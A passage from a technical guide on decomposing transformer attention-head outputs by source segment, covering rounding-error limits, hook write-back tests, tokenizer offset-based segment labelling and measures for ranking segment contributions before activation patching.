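Computers round numbers, so even a correct rebuild rarely matches the head's output exactly. Let u be the largest relative error from rounding one number. In float32, u is $2^{-24}$, about 0.00000006. In bfloat16, which uses half the memory and keeps far fewer digits, u is $2^{-8}$, about 0.004.

Suppose the software rounds each attention weight when it saves it. Each term of the sum is then off by at most a fraction u, which gives

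$$\lVert \hat z - z \rVert \le u \sum_j a_j \lVert v_j \rVert$$

The right-hand side adds up the lengths of the terms, while z is what remains after they have partly cancelled. Dividing by the length of z turns this into a bound on the relative error:

$$\frac{\lVert \hat z - z \rVert}{\lVert z \rVert} \le u\,\kappa, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\sum_j a_j \lVert v_j \rVert}{\lVert z \rVert}$$

The factor κ measures how much the terms cancel, and it is at least one. In the five-token example, the terms' lengths add up to 1.35 and z has length 0.58, so κ is about 2.3.

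If only the question's value vector changes, from (−1, 2) to (−2.12, 0.04), its contribution becomes (−0.53, 0.01). This nearly cancels the other contributions, and z shrinks to (0.01, 0.01). Rounding the weights to bfloat16 still produces an error of about 0.0005, but the relative error rises from 0.09 per cent to 3.7 per cent because z, whose length is the denominator, is about forty times shorter. A 1 per cent limit on relative error would reject this rebuild, although nothing is wrong with it.

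It is better to divide by the combined length of the terms:

$$\text{scaled error} = \frac{\lVert \hat z - z \rVert}{\sum_j a_j \lVert v_j \rVert}$$

This is about 0.0004 in both versions of the example. A large κ still matters because it means z is the small vector that remains after large contributions mostly cancel, so replacing one of them can change z by many times z's length.

The model also rounds z when it stores it, which adds at most another u to the scaled error. Summing n terms in float32 adds an error that typically grows with the square root of n. For 1,000 source positions, this error is typically about 0.000002 and at worst about 0.00006.

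Recomputed weights are less predictable, because an error of δ in a score changes the corresponding weight by a fraction of roughly δ. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so rounding a score of about 20 to bfloat16 can shift it by about 0.06 and change the weight by about 6 per cent. Computing the scores in float32 from the saved queries and keys avoids this error if the model's own kernel also computes them in float32.

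These estimates suggest the following limits for prompts of up to a few thousand tokens. They are rules of thumb, not published standards.

| Recording | Scaled error to expect | Look for a fault above |
|---|---|---|
| float32, weights saved from the run | about 0.000001 | 0.00001 |
| float32, weights recomputed | 0.000001 to 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
| bfloat16, weights saved from the run | 0.0005 to 0.004 | 0.01 |
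| bfloat16, weights recomputed | depends on the scores | repeat in float32 |

A bfloat16 test can miss faults. If the code leaves out a source position that accounts for 0.2 per cent of the combined length, rounding hides the error in bfloat16, but in float32 the error is a couple of hundred times the limit. So the check is worth running once in float32 even when the experiment uses bfloat16, as Wessel's did. On recent NVIDIA GPUs this also means switching off TF32, as Huang and colleagues did. TF32 speeds up float32 multiplication by keeping fewer digits, which causes rounding errors of up to about 0.0005.

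### Two measured cases

Huang and colleagues study how a head's output responds to edits of its keys and values, and they tested their formulas on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model. They took 16 article openings of 511 tokens, tried 32 different next tokens after each, and rebuilt the output of all 14 heads in the last layer. Their formula adds a correction to the unweighted average of the value vectors and is algebraically equal to the plain weighted sum.

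In float64, which has about 16 significant digits, the mean squared error for the combined output of all the heads, after the output projection, was about $10^{-29}$ (a root mean squared error of roughly $3 \times 10^{-15}$). Compared with what the model computed in float32, the mean squared error was $7 \times 10^{-14}$ (a root mean squared error of roughly $2.6 \times 10^{-7}$), and the largest difference in any coordinate was 0.000014.

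The float64 figure looks better but is weaker evidence that the recordings are right. According to the paper, it measures how closely two equivalent ways of evaluating the same expression agree. If a script saved values from the wrong layer, both sides would contain the same mistake and still agree. Only a comparison with the model's own output can reveal that mistake. In that comparison, the largest difference is about fifty times the typical one, so a few coordinates are much less accurate than the average suggests. The paper's float32 replay checks on very small test models allowed an absolute error of 0.00005 and a relative error of 0.0005, which is looser than the limits above but still strict enough to catch most faults.

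Fuxa and Macháček compared attention weights rather than head outputs. They ran the translation model in vLLM in bfloat16 on a selected set of prompts, recomputed the attention rows, and compared them with the weights from a separate run in Transformers. The largest difference was 0.012 and the mean difference was at most 0.0004. The system accepted the same words in both versions.

That is accurate enough for their purpose of finding the word that gets the most attention, but it may not be accurate enough for rebuilding a head's output. In a 500-token prompt, with a mean difference of 0.0004 per weight, the differences in one row could add up to as much as 0.2, and their effect on z depends on the value vectors they multiply. Part of the gap may also come from before the recomputation, because the two programs round differently in every earlier layer and so give the head different queries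 and keys. Comparing the rebuilt z with the z from the same run removes that source of disagreement.

### Writing vectors back

Once the vectors match, the patching hook still needs a write-back test, which runs the prompt again, overwrites an activation with that run's own vector, and checks that the logits stay the same. There are two versions of this test, and they check different things.

Writing back the recorded z tests only the hook. If the software is deterministic, the logits should be identical to the last bit. A change means the hook writes to the wrong place or converts the vector to another number format. This test doesn't use the weights or value vectors, so it passes even when all of them are wrong. It also passes if the script reads and writes the wrong head consistently.

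Writing back the rebuilt $\hat z$ tests the decomposition as it will be used. Rounding will now shift the logits slightly, but the shift should be tiny compared with the effect under study. In the Eiffel Tower example, the two unedited runs differed by 7 in logit difference, so a shift of 0.007 would be 0.1% of that range. The test means little if the head hardly affects the answer, because even a badly wrong vector would then leave the logits almost unchanged, so the direct comparison of $\hat z$ with $z$ comes first.

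A hook that never runs passes both versions, because it changes nothing. To rule this out, write in something that ought to matter, such as a vector of zeros, and confirm that the output changes. In the TransformerLens notebook, zeroing the values of one head in the first layer of GPT-2 small raises the model's prediction loss on the sentence from 3.999 to 5.453. (The notebook's text says head 7 and its code zeroes head 8, a slip that no shape check would catch.)

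Batch size can also change the logits, since GPUs may add numbers in a different order when they process several prompts together. In one experiment, Huang and colleagues found that the logit difference of an unedited prompt changed by up to 0.000046 between running alone and running in a batch. They therefore put an unedited copy of the prompt in every batch and measured each effect against that copy. In a separate demonstration, they installed an intervention that changed nothing, and the model generated the same tokens. Comparing logits is a stricter test, because they can change a lot before a different token has the highest logit.

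Two software problems can make these tests confusing. TransformerLens hooks stay attached to the model until something removes them. According to the notebook, an error in the middle of a run can leave them in place, so that later "unedited" runs contain an old patch. Calling `model.reset_hooks()` clears them. Attention paths can also give different results for reasons other than rounding. A change to the Transformers code, shown on SemanticDiff, fixes a bug in which the fast attention paths silently ignored some of GPT-2's scaling options, while the slow path applied them. With that bug, weights from the slow path would not have rebuilt a head output from the fast one.

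### Symptoms and likely causes

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The software returns no attention weights | fused kernel | eager attention, or recompute rows from queries and keys |
| The recorder's buffers stay empty in a compiled model | the compiler deleted the recorder | add its zero output to the attention output |
| Right direction, wrong length | missing sink, or weights rescaled to sum to one | use the weights as the model computed them |
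| Weights sum to less than one | a sink, which is normal in gpt-oss, or missing source positions | check the architecture, then the range of positions |
| Each coordinate is off by its own factor between zero and one | gate on the head output | record the gate and apply it to each contribution |
| Head 0 rebuilds but most other heads don't | query heads matched to the wrong keys and values | correct `kv(h)` and test every head |
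| Errors appear only in longer prompts | sliding window, or a shortened store of keys and values | apply the layer's mask and check the position offset |
| Value vectors are missing or have an unexpected length | compressed values | expand them, or sum first and expand afterwards |
| z rebuilds, but the layer's output doesn't | normalisation after attention, or a missing output bias | apply the recorded divisor and add the bias |
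| The difference is the same vector in every prompt | value bias folded in one copy of the weights only | use one version of the weights throughout |
| Recomputed weights are wrong in every head | queries and keys saved before rotation or normalisation, or a wrong scaling factor | save what the kernel receives |
| A float32 rebuild is off by about 0.0005 | TF32 | switch it off |
| Large relative error, small scaled error | contributions cancel | judge by the scaled error |
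| A saved activation changes after a patch | the hook edited it in place | save a copy |
| Unedited runs give new results after a crash | an old hook is still attached | reset the hooks |
| Writing in zeros changes nothing | the hook never ran, or the head has no effect on this prompt | test the hook on a head that is known to matter |
| All positions together rebuild z, but the segments don't | a segment mask leaves out or repeats a position | check the partition |

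## Dividing the prompt into segments without overlap or gaps

Summing over source positions can reproduce a head's output exactly even when the segments are wrong. A token may have the wrong label, belong to two segments, or belong to none. The researcher has to find out which tokens belong to each stretch of text, and then test that assignment.

### From characters to token positions

Document boundaries are easiest to state as character positions in the prompt text, but attention weights and value vectors are indexed by token position. An offset mapping connects the two by listing where each token's characters start and end in the text. According to Hugging Face's *Fast tokenizers’ special powers*, the company's "fast" tokenizers keep this mapping and return it when `return_offsets_mapping=True` is set. In the sentence "My name is Sylvain and I work at Hugging Face in Brooklyn.", the tokenizer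 for one BERT model splits "Sylvain" into four tokens, with offsets (11, 12), (12, 14), (14, 16) and (16, 18). The second number in each pair is the position of the first character after the token, so the whole name occupies characters 11 through 17.

It's best to record each segment's start and end while assembling the prompt. Searching the finished text is riskier because words repeat. In the Lisbon prompt, a search for "meeting" finds the document's copy first, even if the researcher wanted the one in the question. A chat model's template wraps the prompt in extra text and may trim spaces, so the researcher needs to produce the full templated text, locate the segments in it, and then tokenize it. If the template has already added the start token, the tokenizer should not add a second one.

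The safest way to store the result is one label per position. Every label starts as "everything else", and the code then overwrites the ones it can identify:

```
# positions count from 0; t is the destination position
label = ["everything else"] * (t + 1)

for j in range(min(prompt_length, t + 1)):
    if ids[j] in special_ids: continue
    b, e = offsets[j]
    c = first non-space character position in text[b:e]
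    if c exists: label[j] = segment_at(c)

for j in range(prompt_length, t + 1):
    label[j] = "generated text"
label[0] = "start token"
label[t] = "current token"
```

`segment_at(c)` returns the segment whose character span contains c, or "everything else" if none does. Each position gets one segment label, and each segment's mask is a list of ones and zeros that marks the positions with its label. This prevents a position from being in two segments or in none, which can happen when masks are written separately. The character spans still need an overlap check, because `segment_at` will pick one of two overlapping spans without warning.

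Offsets have some traps:

- Special tokens that the tokenizer adds get the offsets (0, 0). A rule that accepts any token lying within a span will therefore put the start token in whichever segment begins at character 0.
- If the researcher has already split the text into words, the offsets restart at zero for each word, as a reply in the forum thread *Bug with tokernizer's offset mapping for NER problems?* explains.
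- The feature may be missing. Hugging Face's *Encoding*, the documentation for a pre-release of version 1.0 of its Tokenizers library, lists offsets among the functions that are not yet available. A script that depends on them should fix the library version.

Without offsets, one can decode each token separately and add up the lengths of the strings, provided the joined strings reproduce the prompt.

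### Tokens that straddle a boundary

Tokenizers split text without regard to where a document ends. Many attach a space to the word after it, and some have a single token for a full stop followed by a blank line. If the document ends with that full stop and the blank line is a separator, the token contains both the end of the document and the separator.

The head gives each token one attention weight and one value vector, so a token that spans two segments has to be assigned to one of them. The code above assigns each token by its first non-space character, so a token containing a full stop and a blank line goes to the document, and one containing a space and "Where" goes to the question. A token containing only spaces or line breaks stays in "everything else". Any sensible rule works if the researcher fixes it before seeing the results and applies it to both the donor and recipient prompts.

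When a token contains meaningful characters from two segments, it's better to change the prompt, for example by adding a line break between the segments, which usually makes the tokenizer split there. Another option is to tokenize each segment separately and join the lists of tokens, which makes every boundary exact. The model may then receive different tokens than it would in normal use, in which case the experiment tests a slightly unusual input.

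A single character can also span several tokens, as emoji often do. Those tokens may have identical offsets, which is harmless because each still has its own position.

### Positions that need their own label

The start token should have its own segment because it often gets a great deal of attention while contributing little. *Contribution Weights* found that attention weights in a Llama model explained only 5.5 per cent of the variance in its measure of each token's contribution, but 44.9 per cent when the first token was excluded. One unusual position can therefore dominate any statistic about the segment that contains it. In models without a start token, the first position should still have its own segment, whatever token it holds.

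If the (0, 0) trap assigns the start token to the document in the five-token example, the document's attention mass rises from 0.30 to 0.70, but its contribution changes only from (0.5, −0.2) to (0.54, −0.2). Someone looking only at the masses would conclude that the head reads mostly from the document.

Chat templates add markers that open and close each turn, along with role names such as "user". Some also insert a default system message or a date. None of these tokens are part of the document or the question, and neither are separators and headings such as "Document:". They may still carry information, since earlier heads may have copied the city from the document to the marker that follows it. Giving that marker the document's label would hide this step when tracing where the information travelled.

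The current token, at the destination position, gets its own segment even though it is also part of a longer stretch of text, such as the question. Its value vector is computed from the same residual stream that the head will write to, so it may reflect anything that earlier layers have gathered there. The label has to move with the destination, so when the model generates another token, the previous token returns to the segment that contains its text.

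Text the model has already generated forms another segment, which runs from the end of the prompt to just before the current token. The researcher should keep the token ids from generation because decoding ids into text and encoding the text again doesn't always return the same ids, as the forum thread *Return_offsets_mapping when decoding* notes. One changed token can shift every later position.

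Padding tokens, which software adds so that prompts in a batch have equal length, belong to no segment because the head can't attend to them. If the padding comes first, every label has to shift by the number of padding tokens, and the start token is no longer at position 0.

### Why "everything else" should be explicit

If a researcher labels only the segments of interest, such as the document and the question, the contributions won't add up to z, and the researcher can't tell whether the difference comes from unlabelled tokens or from a mistake.

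The unlabelled part can also receive most of a head's attention. In Fuxa and Macháček's translation system, heads were selected because they track which source word matches which translated word. Even so, 81 per cent of these heads' attention went to parts of the prompt outside the sentence being translated, including the template and the translation accepted so far.

*When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) likewise lists "other prompt tokens" and generated history alongside the segments of main interest. If "everything else" contributes a lot, the next step is to divide it further, for example into template markers and headings.

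The "everything else" segment contains every position not assigned to another segment, including any that the code failed to identify. If the search for the document finds nothing, all the document's tokens end up there and the totals still come out right, so it's worth printing the segment's tokens and reading them.

### Five checks, in order

1. Add the segment masks together. Every readable position should get exactly 1.
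2. Add the segments' attention masses. The total should equal the sum of the recorded attention row, which is 1 for an ordinary softmax and less for a model with a learned sink.
3. Add the segment contributions and compare the result with the model's own z, using the error measures from the previous section.
4. Decode the tokens and read them next to their labels.
5. Change the recorded value vectors of one segment and recompute the contributions. Only that segment's contribution should change.

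The first row of this table shows the correct partition of the five-token example. The next three rows include positions twice or omit them, and the last row has one token in the wrong segment.

| Partition | Total mass | Rebuilt z | Relative error | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | 1.00 | (0.29, 0.5) | 0 | 1.000 |
| position 3 counted twice | 1.20 | (0.69, 0.3) | 0.77 | 0.805 |
| start token dropped | 0.60 | (0.25, 0.5) | 0.07 | 0.998 |
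| 3 and 5 counted twice, 4 dropped | 1.00 | (0.94, 0) | 1.42 | 0.502 |
| position 3 labelled as question | 1.00 | (0.29, 0.5) | 0 | 1.000 |

Adding the masks takes the least compute of any check, since the model doesn't have to run. Any position where the sum isn't 1 is faulty. If position 3 is in both the document and the question, the masks add up to 1, 1, 2, 1, 1. If the start token is missing, they add up to 0, 1, 1, 1, 1.

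This check, however, requires the right list of positions. Suppose a researcher builds masks for positions 1 to 4, then moves the destination to position 5. The masks cover all four positions once, but the attention masses add up to only 0.95 because the current token is missing. Comparing this total with the sum of the recorded attention row reveals the error. In a sliding-window layer, a position outside the window has no weight, so omitting it doesn't change the total. It therefore helps to also test a layer that can attend to the whole prompt.

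The attention total also detects a missing start token more reliably than the rebuilt vector does. Leaving out the start token removes 40 per cent of the attention, but the rebuilt vector's relative error is only 0.07 and its cosine similarity is 0.998. The scaled error from the previous section is 0.03, which exceeds the suggested bfloat16 limit of 0.01. If the start token's value vector were ten times shorter, the scaled error would be only 0.003, within the limit, but the attention total would still be 0.60.

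Attention weights can sum to 1 even when the segments overlap and leave gaps. Positions 3 and 5 have a combined weight of 0.25, the same as position 4. If the segments count positions 3 and 5 twice and omit position 4, the weights still total exactly 1.00, but the rebuilt vector differs from z by more than the length of z. Comparing the sum of the contributions with z reveals the error.

Checking that the segment contributions add up to the head's output doesn't detect a token assigned to the wrong segment. If position 3, a document token, is labeled as part of the question, the document's contribution shrinks from (0.5, −0.2) to (0.1, 0), and the question's changes from (−0.25, 0.5) to (0.15, 0.3). The two contributions still add up to the same vector, so the reconstruction error stays at zero. But the question now appears to increase the first coordinate when it actually decreases it, and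 a patch of "the document" would leave out the document token that contributes most.

Somebody has to read the tokens in each segment. The token ids should come from the list that went into the model, because tokenizing the text again could repeat or hide an earlier mistake. For a large set of prompts, a script can join the document's tokens, decode them together and compare the result with the document's text, allowing for the rule about boundary tokens. It can also check that "Lisbon" in the recipient prompt and "Oslo" in the donor prompt carry the document label, and that the two prompts have the same labels at matching positions. A person can then take a sample of prompts and read the first and last few tokens of each segment, where errors are most likely.

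Reading the tokens also catches masks that are off by one position. Suppose the researcher tokenized the text without a start token, but the model ran with one. The document label then falls on positions 1 and 2, the question label on position 3 and the current-token label on position 4, with position 5 left for "everything else". Every position still has one label, and all the totals are correct. But the document appears to have a mass of 0.50 and a contribution of (0.14, 0). Decoding the tokens reveals the error, because the start token is labelled as part of the document.

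The last check tests how the code computes contributions. Doubling the document's saved value vectors, without rerunning the model, should change its contribution from (0.5, −0.2) to (1, −0.4) and leave the others unchanged. Editing the prompt and rerunning the model would also change attention weights and later value vectors, so the other contributions could change even if the code were correct.

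A common mistake is to compute "everything else" by subtracting the named contributions from z. The total then matches z even if the named contributions are wrong. In the example, if the code computes the start token's contribution this way and counts position 3 twice in the document, the start token appears to contribute (−0.36, 0.2) instead of (0.04, 0), but the total still equals z. Doubling the document's values reveals the error because the start token's computed contribution also changes. Computing every contribution from its own positions fixes this.

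It helps to repeat this check at one position chosen by hand. If the researcher finds "Lisbon" by eye and alters only that token's recorded value vector, the document's contribution should change. If the question's contribution changes instead, the token's segment label is wrong.

### A published partition: *TPA*

*TPA*, first released in December 2025, uses a partition of this kind to detect hallucinations in systems that answer from retrieved text. It counts a response as hallucinated if the response contains something inconsistent with that text. For each generated token, the method divides the readable positions into four sets:

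- the user's query
- the retrieved text
- the output generated so far, apart from its latest token
- the current token

The paper describes the sets as disjoint and exhaustive, and uses them to divide up the probability the model gave to each token it generated. It calculates a provisional probability from the residual stream before and after each component, using the model's final matrix and a softmax. The component's share is the difference between these two probabilities. The intermediate probabilities cancel when the shares are added, so the shares sum exactly to the final probability.

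Next, the method divides an attention layer's share among its heads. It exponentiates the amount each head adds to the token's logit, then divides by the sum of these exponentials over all heads. Every head therefore gets a share with the same sign as the layer's total, even a head whose own contribution has the opposite sign.

The four position sets come in at the last step. Write $\Delta P_h$ for the share of head h and $m_{h,S}$ for the attention mass that this head puts on set S. The set's share in the layer is

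$$\Delta P_S = \sum_h \Delta P_h\, m_{h,S}$$

This uses only attention mass and ignores the contents of the value vectors. Suppose the head in the five-token example has a share of 0.10. The document gets 0.03, the question 0.025 and the current token 0.005. The start token would get 0.04, but of the four sets it fits only in the query, which comes first in the paper's prompt layout. The query's share is then 0.065, more than twice the document's, although most of it comes from a token that contributes almost nothing to z. Template markers and separators also have to count as query or retrieved text.

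The sets, as written, also overlap once per response. When the model is about to generate its first token, the current position is the last position of the prompt, which is already in the retrieved text. If that position has a weight of 0.05, the masses add up to 1.05. Adding the masks would reveal the overlap, and removing the current position from the other sets would fix it. In its analysis of computing cost, the paper divides by the total mass, which restores the sum to one but still counts the position twice. The effect is probably small, since it concerns one token per response.

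The seven sources are the four sets, the initial embedding, the MLPs and the final normalisation step. *TPA* averages each source's share over the nouns in a response, then over the verbs, and so on for 18 parts of speech. This gives 126 numbers per response, and a classifier learns from labelled examples which patterns go with hallucination. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the fraction of hallucinated responses a detector finds with the fraction of responses it flags that are hallucinated.

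| Benchmark | Model that wrote the responses | *TPA* | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Llama 2 7B | 0.724 | 0.719 |
| RAGTruth | Llama 2 13B | 0.798 | 0.773 |
| RAGTruth | Llama 3 8B | 0.784 | 0.780 |
| RAGTruth | Mistral 7B | 0.870 | 0.800 |
| RAGTruth | Qwen3-8B | 0.601 | 0.549 |
| Dolly | Llama 2 7B | 0.753 | 0.783 |
| Dolly | Llama 2 13B | 0.808 | 0.760 |
| Dolly | Llama 3 8B | 0.753 | 0.710 |

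*TPA* has the best F1 score in seven of the eight settings. Its lead on RAGTruth is not statistically significant for Llama 3 8B, and its wide margins for Mistral and Qwen are over only two other methods. Dolly has just 100 responses per model. The labels for Qwen3-8B came from another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, which agreed with human labels 82 per cent of the time in a separate test.

The paper also reports AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random hallucinated response above a random faithful one. On RAGTruth, *TPA* has the highest AUC for every model except Llama 3 8B, where it scores 0.821 and a competing method scores 0.826. The Dolly figures are hard to trust because the published table gives one competing method a negative AUC, which is impossible.

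Much of the performance depends on grouping tokens by part of speech. Using a plain average over all tokens instead lowers the F1 score from 0.724 to 0.706 for Llama 2 7B on RAGTruth, below the best competing method, and from 0.808 to 0.583 for Llama 2 13B on Dolly. Removing a source usually lowers performance too, though removing the current token's share slightly improved it for Mistral 7B.

These results are good evidence that the seven shares carry information about hallucination, but much weaker evidence that each share measures what its segment supplied. A classifier trained separately for each model can adjust to a mistake that appears in every response, such as counting the start token's attention as the query's. A patching experiment can't, because it replaces exactly the positions that the mask selects.

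## Measuring each segment's share to choose what to patch

Llama 3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads. With four segments and one destination position, patching every contribution separately takes 4,096 forward passes for each pair of prompts, or about 410,000 for a hundred pairs. Researchers therefore rank the contributions with a measure that needs less compute and patch only the highest-ranked ones.

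### Five measures

The simplest measure, which *TPA* used, is the attention mass $m_S$, the sum of the attention weights on the segment. The norm of the segment's contribution, $\lVert c_S \rVert$, also takes the value vectors into account.

The signed projection also takes direction into account. It measures how far the contribution points along the head's total output:

$$p_S = \frac{c_S \cdot z}{\lVert z \rVert^2}$$

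These shares sum to one because the contributions sum to z. A segment with a negative share opposes the output.

A logit projection replaces z with a direction that matters for the answer. Write $u_{\text{Lisbon}}$ and $u_{\text{Oslo}}$ for the rows of the model's final matrix that produce those two logits. Then

$$\ell_S = c_S \cdot d, \qquad d = W_O^\top (u_{\text{Lisbon}} - u_{\text{Oslo}})$$

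Apart from the final rescaling step, $\ell_S$ is the amount that the segment adds directly to the difference between the two logits.

The gradient estimate needs a proposed replacement $c'_S$, such as the donor's contribution. It is the dot product of the proposed change with the score's gradient in the recipient run:

$$\text{estimate}_S = (c'_S - c_S) \cdot g, \qquad g = \frac{\partial\, \text{score}}{\partial z}$$

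The first four measures need no donor, so the five-token example is enough to compute them. The logit direction d here is (1, 0).

| Measure | Start token | Document | Question | Current token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| attention mass | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| norm | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| projection onto z | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| projection onto (1, 0) | 0.04 | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0 |

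The segments rank differently in each row. The start token comes first by attention mass and last by norm. The document and the question supply vectors of nearly equal length, but the question's share of z is four times the document's, because most of z lies in the second coordinate, where the question adds 0.5 and the document subtracts 0.2. The logit direction has no component in that coordinate. Along the logit direction, the document pushes towards Lisbon, the question pushes towards Oslo, and the current token has no effect, although it supplies 30 per cent of z.

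So the choice of measure depends on the question:

- Attention mass tells you where the head read.
- The norm tells you how large a vector came from each segment.
- The projection onto z tells you which segments account for what the head wrote.
- The logit projection tells you which answer each segment favoured directly.
- The gradient estimate predicts how much a particular patch would change the score.

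For choosing patches, the gradient estimate is the closest match. The others are more useful for interpreting what it finds.

All of these measures except the norm add up when segments are merged. The document's two tokens have norms of 0.10 and 0.45, but the document's norm is 0.54 rather than 0.55 because the two vectors don't point in quite the same direction. If they pointed in opposite directions, the document's norm would be 0.35.

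### Computing norms and projections after the output projection

The norm and the projection onto z also depend on where they are computed. Using the $W_O$ from the second section, which maps (x, y) to (x, 2y, x + y), the same contributions give:

| Measure after the output projection | Start token | Document | Question | Current token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| norm | 0.06 | 0.71 | 1.06 | 0.45 |
| projection onto the head's output | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.66 | 0.33 |

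The document's share falls from 13 per cent to just below zero, because $W_O$ doubles the coordinate in which the document's vector opposes the rest. The values to use are those after the projection, since they describe what the head adds to the residual stream. Kobayashi and colleagues compute their measures at this point, as does *Contribution Weights*. The choice doesn't affect attention mass, which doesn't use the vectors, or the logit projection, which already includes $W_O$.

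Bias folding also changes the contributions, as the second section showed, so a ranking should state which convention it uses.

Attention masses also can't be used to compare how much different heads write, because they sum to one in every head (unless the model has a learned sink), whether the head writes a long vector or almost nothing. *Contribution Weights* therefore defines a second version of its measure, which projects each contribution onto the combined output of all heads in the layer. The shares then sum to one across the layer, and a head that writes little gets a small total.

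### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a position that receives a lot of attention in many heads, regardless of the text. In models that generate text, it is usually the first token. Sinks are the main reason not to rank segments by attention alone.

Kobayashi and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2020 in BERT, a model that reads text in both directions. They ran 992 Wikipedia passages through its 144 heads. Each passage had two paragraphs, with a separator token after each. The separators received very high attention weights, but their weighted vectors were generally short. Across heads and passages, the rank correlation between a separator's attention weight and the length of its unweighted vector was −0.69, so the short vectors largely offset the high weights. For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06.

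They also found that BERT gives common words shorter vectors. The correlation between a word's frequency rank and its vector length was 0.75, while attention weights were almost unrelated to frequency. A segment full of common words may therefore contribute less than its total attention weight suggests.

*Contribution Weights* reports the same mismatch in newer models. In Llama 3.1-8B, the first token received 71 per cent of the attention on average but supplied only 14 per cent of the output, measured by signed projection. The paper gives identical figures for a 3B model. It looks like one row was copied by mistake, so the exact numbers may be wrong.

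A sink can still matter when its contribution is small. In the same paper, the first token's value vectors pointed slightly away from those of other tokens, with a cosine similarity of about −0.2, while the other tokens' vectors had a similarity of about +0.2 with one another. The researchers shrank the first token's value vector towards zero in layers 2 to 30 of the 8B model, using 128 texts of 1,024 tokens. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose steadily as the vector shrank.

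Their explanation is that many small attention weights add up to an unwanted push in a shared direction, and the sink partly cancels it. A simple formula describes the effect on the length of the head's output o. Let a be the sink's attention weight, s the length of its value vector, κ the length of the attention-weighted average of the other value vectors, and γ the dot product of that average with the sink's vector:

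$$\lVert o \rVert^2 \approx a^2 s^2 + 2a(1-a)\gamma + (1-a)^2 \kappa^2$$

If s is 0.2, κ is 1 and the cosine similarity is −0.2, then γ is −0.04. The output is shortest, with a length of 0.19, when the sink has about 93 per cent of the attention. At 100 per cent the length is 0.20, so the difference is small here, and most of the suppression comes from attending to a short vector. The perplexity result is stronger evidence that the sink's contribution matters. It also means that deleting the start token's contribution is a poor choice for a control that should change nothing.

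### Does direction improve the ranking?

To test whether its measure finds important tokens, *Contribution Weights* ranked tokens by four different scores: attention weight, attention weight times vector length, that product divided by the length of the layer's output, and the absolute value of the signed projection. For each head, the researchers averaged a token's score over all later destination positions. They then set the value vectors of the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked tokens to zero in every layer and measured the change in perplexity. If a ranking is good, zeroing the top tokens should raise perplexity a lot, while zeroing the bottom tokens should have little effect.

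The signed projection did best on both tests at every removal rate, in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Attention weight did worst, and adding direction helped more than adding length. The ranking was the same on maths problems and educational web pages.

These results support using direction, but the experiment removed many tokens from all layers at once and measured prediction of the whole text, whereas a segment patch changes one contribution in one head and measures one answer. The researchers also ranked tokens separately within each layer, while someone choosing patches would probably want to rank them across all layers together. When the researchers did that, the results became less stable and the signed projection's advantage narrowed, though it still performed better in most conditions.

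In the paper's second analysis, which covered tokens other than the first, attention weight times vector length explained 58 per cent of the variance in the signed projection, while attention weight times cosine similarity explained 83 per cent. This is less informative than it looks, because the signed projection is by definition the product of attention weight, relative length and cosine similarity. The regression shows which of these factors vary most, but it doesn't show which tokens affect the model's output.

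### Scoring segments by the answer

A contribution can make up much of z and still have nothing to do with the answer. Chughtai and colleagues avoided this problem by splitting each head's effect on the logits by source token, a method called direct logit attribution. They used 106 short factual prompts covering ten relations, such as "plays the sport of", to classify heads in Pythia-2.8b. For each head, they compared the subject tokens' average contribution to the correct answer's logit with that of the relation tokens. They called it a subject head if the subject tokens contributed more than ten times as much, a relation head if the ratio was more than ten to one the other way, and a mixed head otherwise. They acknowledge that these boundaries are somewhat arbitrary.

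The classification showed that a head can make a large logit contribution that doesn't reflect the question in the prompt. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", some subject heads raised the logit of "basketball". Relation heads raised the logits of many other countries about as much as that of the correct one. A relation head would look like a source of the fact if we measured only the correct answer's logit, which is another reason to use the logit difference between two answers.

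Gema and colleagues used the same kind of projection to find heads that retrieve information without copying it. Their test prompts come from the NoLiMa benchmark. Each has a text of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens containing one relevant statement, and a question that shares few or no words with that statement. Their method, LOCOS, adds up each head's contribution to the correct answer's logit from the statement's tokens, then subtracts the average contribution of a stretch of the same length elsewhere in the text.

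The subtraction matters because long segments accumulate large totals. Suppose the 12 tokens of the statement add 4.7 to the correct logit, and the other 2,988 tokens add 58.3 in total. An average stretch of 12 tokens from the rest of the prompt then adds only 0.23. This head reads the answer from the statement, but ranking segments by total would put the rest of the prompt first. The total is still the right measure for patching, because a patch replaces a segment's whole contribution. The length-adjusted comparison is better for deciding whether a head reads selectively from a document.

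To test the ranking, they disabled the top heads in six models and measured the overlap between the generated and correct answers on 800 separate trials. On Qwen3-8B the results were:

| Heads disabled | Overlap with the correct answer |
|---|---|
| none | 0.401 |
| top 50 by LOCOS | 0.000 |
| top 50 by the best earlier attention-based score | 0.292 |

Disabling random heads left the overlap between 0.358 and 0.402. With the LOCOS heads disabled, recall of well-known facts and performance on simple arithmetic stayed near their usual levels, so the damage was fairly specific to retrieval.

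LOCOS picks heads that raise the correct logit, so removing them is bound to lower it, which could make the test circular. Gema and colleagues therefore also disabled the 50 heads with the most negative scores, whose contributions to the correct logit came mainly from outside the relevant statement. Performance hardly changed, which is good evidence that the source of a contribution matters as well as its size.

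The most useful test for choosing a measure replaced the logit projection with attention mass and kept everything else the same. Logit projection did more damage in three of the six models. With 50 heads disabled, it reduced the overlap to 0.000 in Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.148 for attention mass, and to 0.077 in Qwen3-32B, compared with 0.346. The two measures were about equal in two models, and attention mass did more damage in Gemma-3-27B, where disabling 20 heads reduced the overlap to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for logit projection. Logit projection therefore seems more reliable, but when positions are compared fairly, attention mass works better than its poor record with sinks might suggest.

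These tests ranked whole heads rather than the segments within them. To disable a head, the researchers replaced its query with a fixed average, which stopped it from directing its attention according to the text. This changes every segment's attention weight at once, so the results show that the selected heads matter as a group, but not what would happen if we replaced only the relevant statement's contribution in one of them.

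### Estimating the effect of a patch

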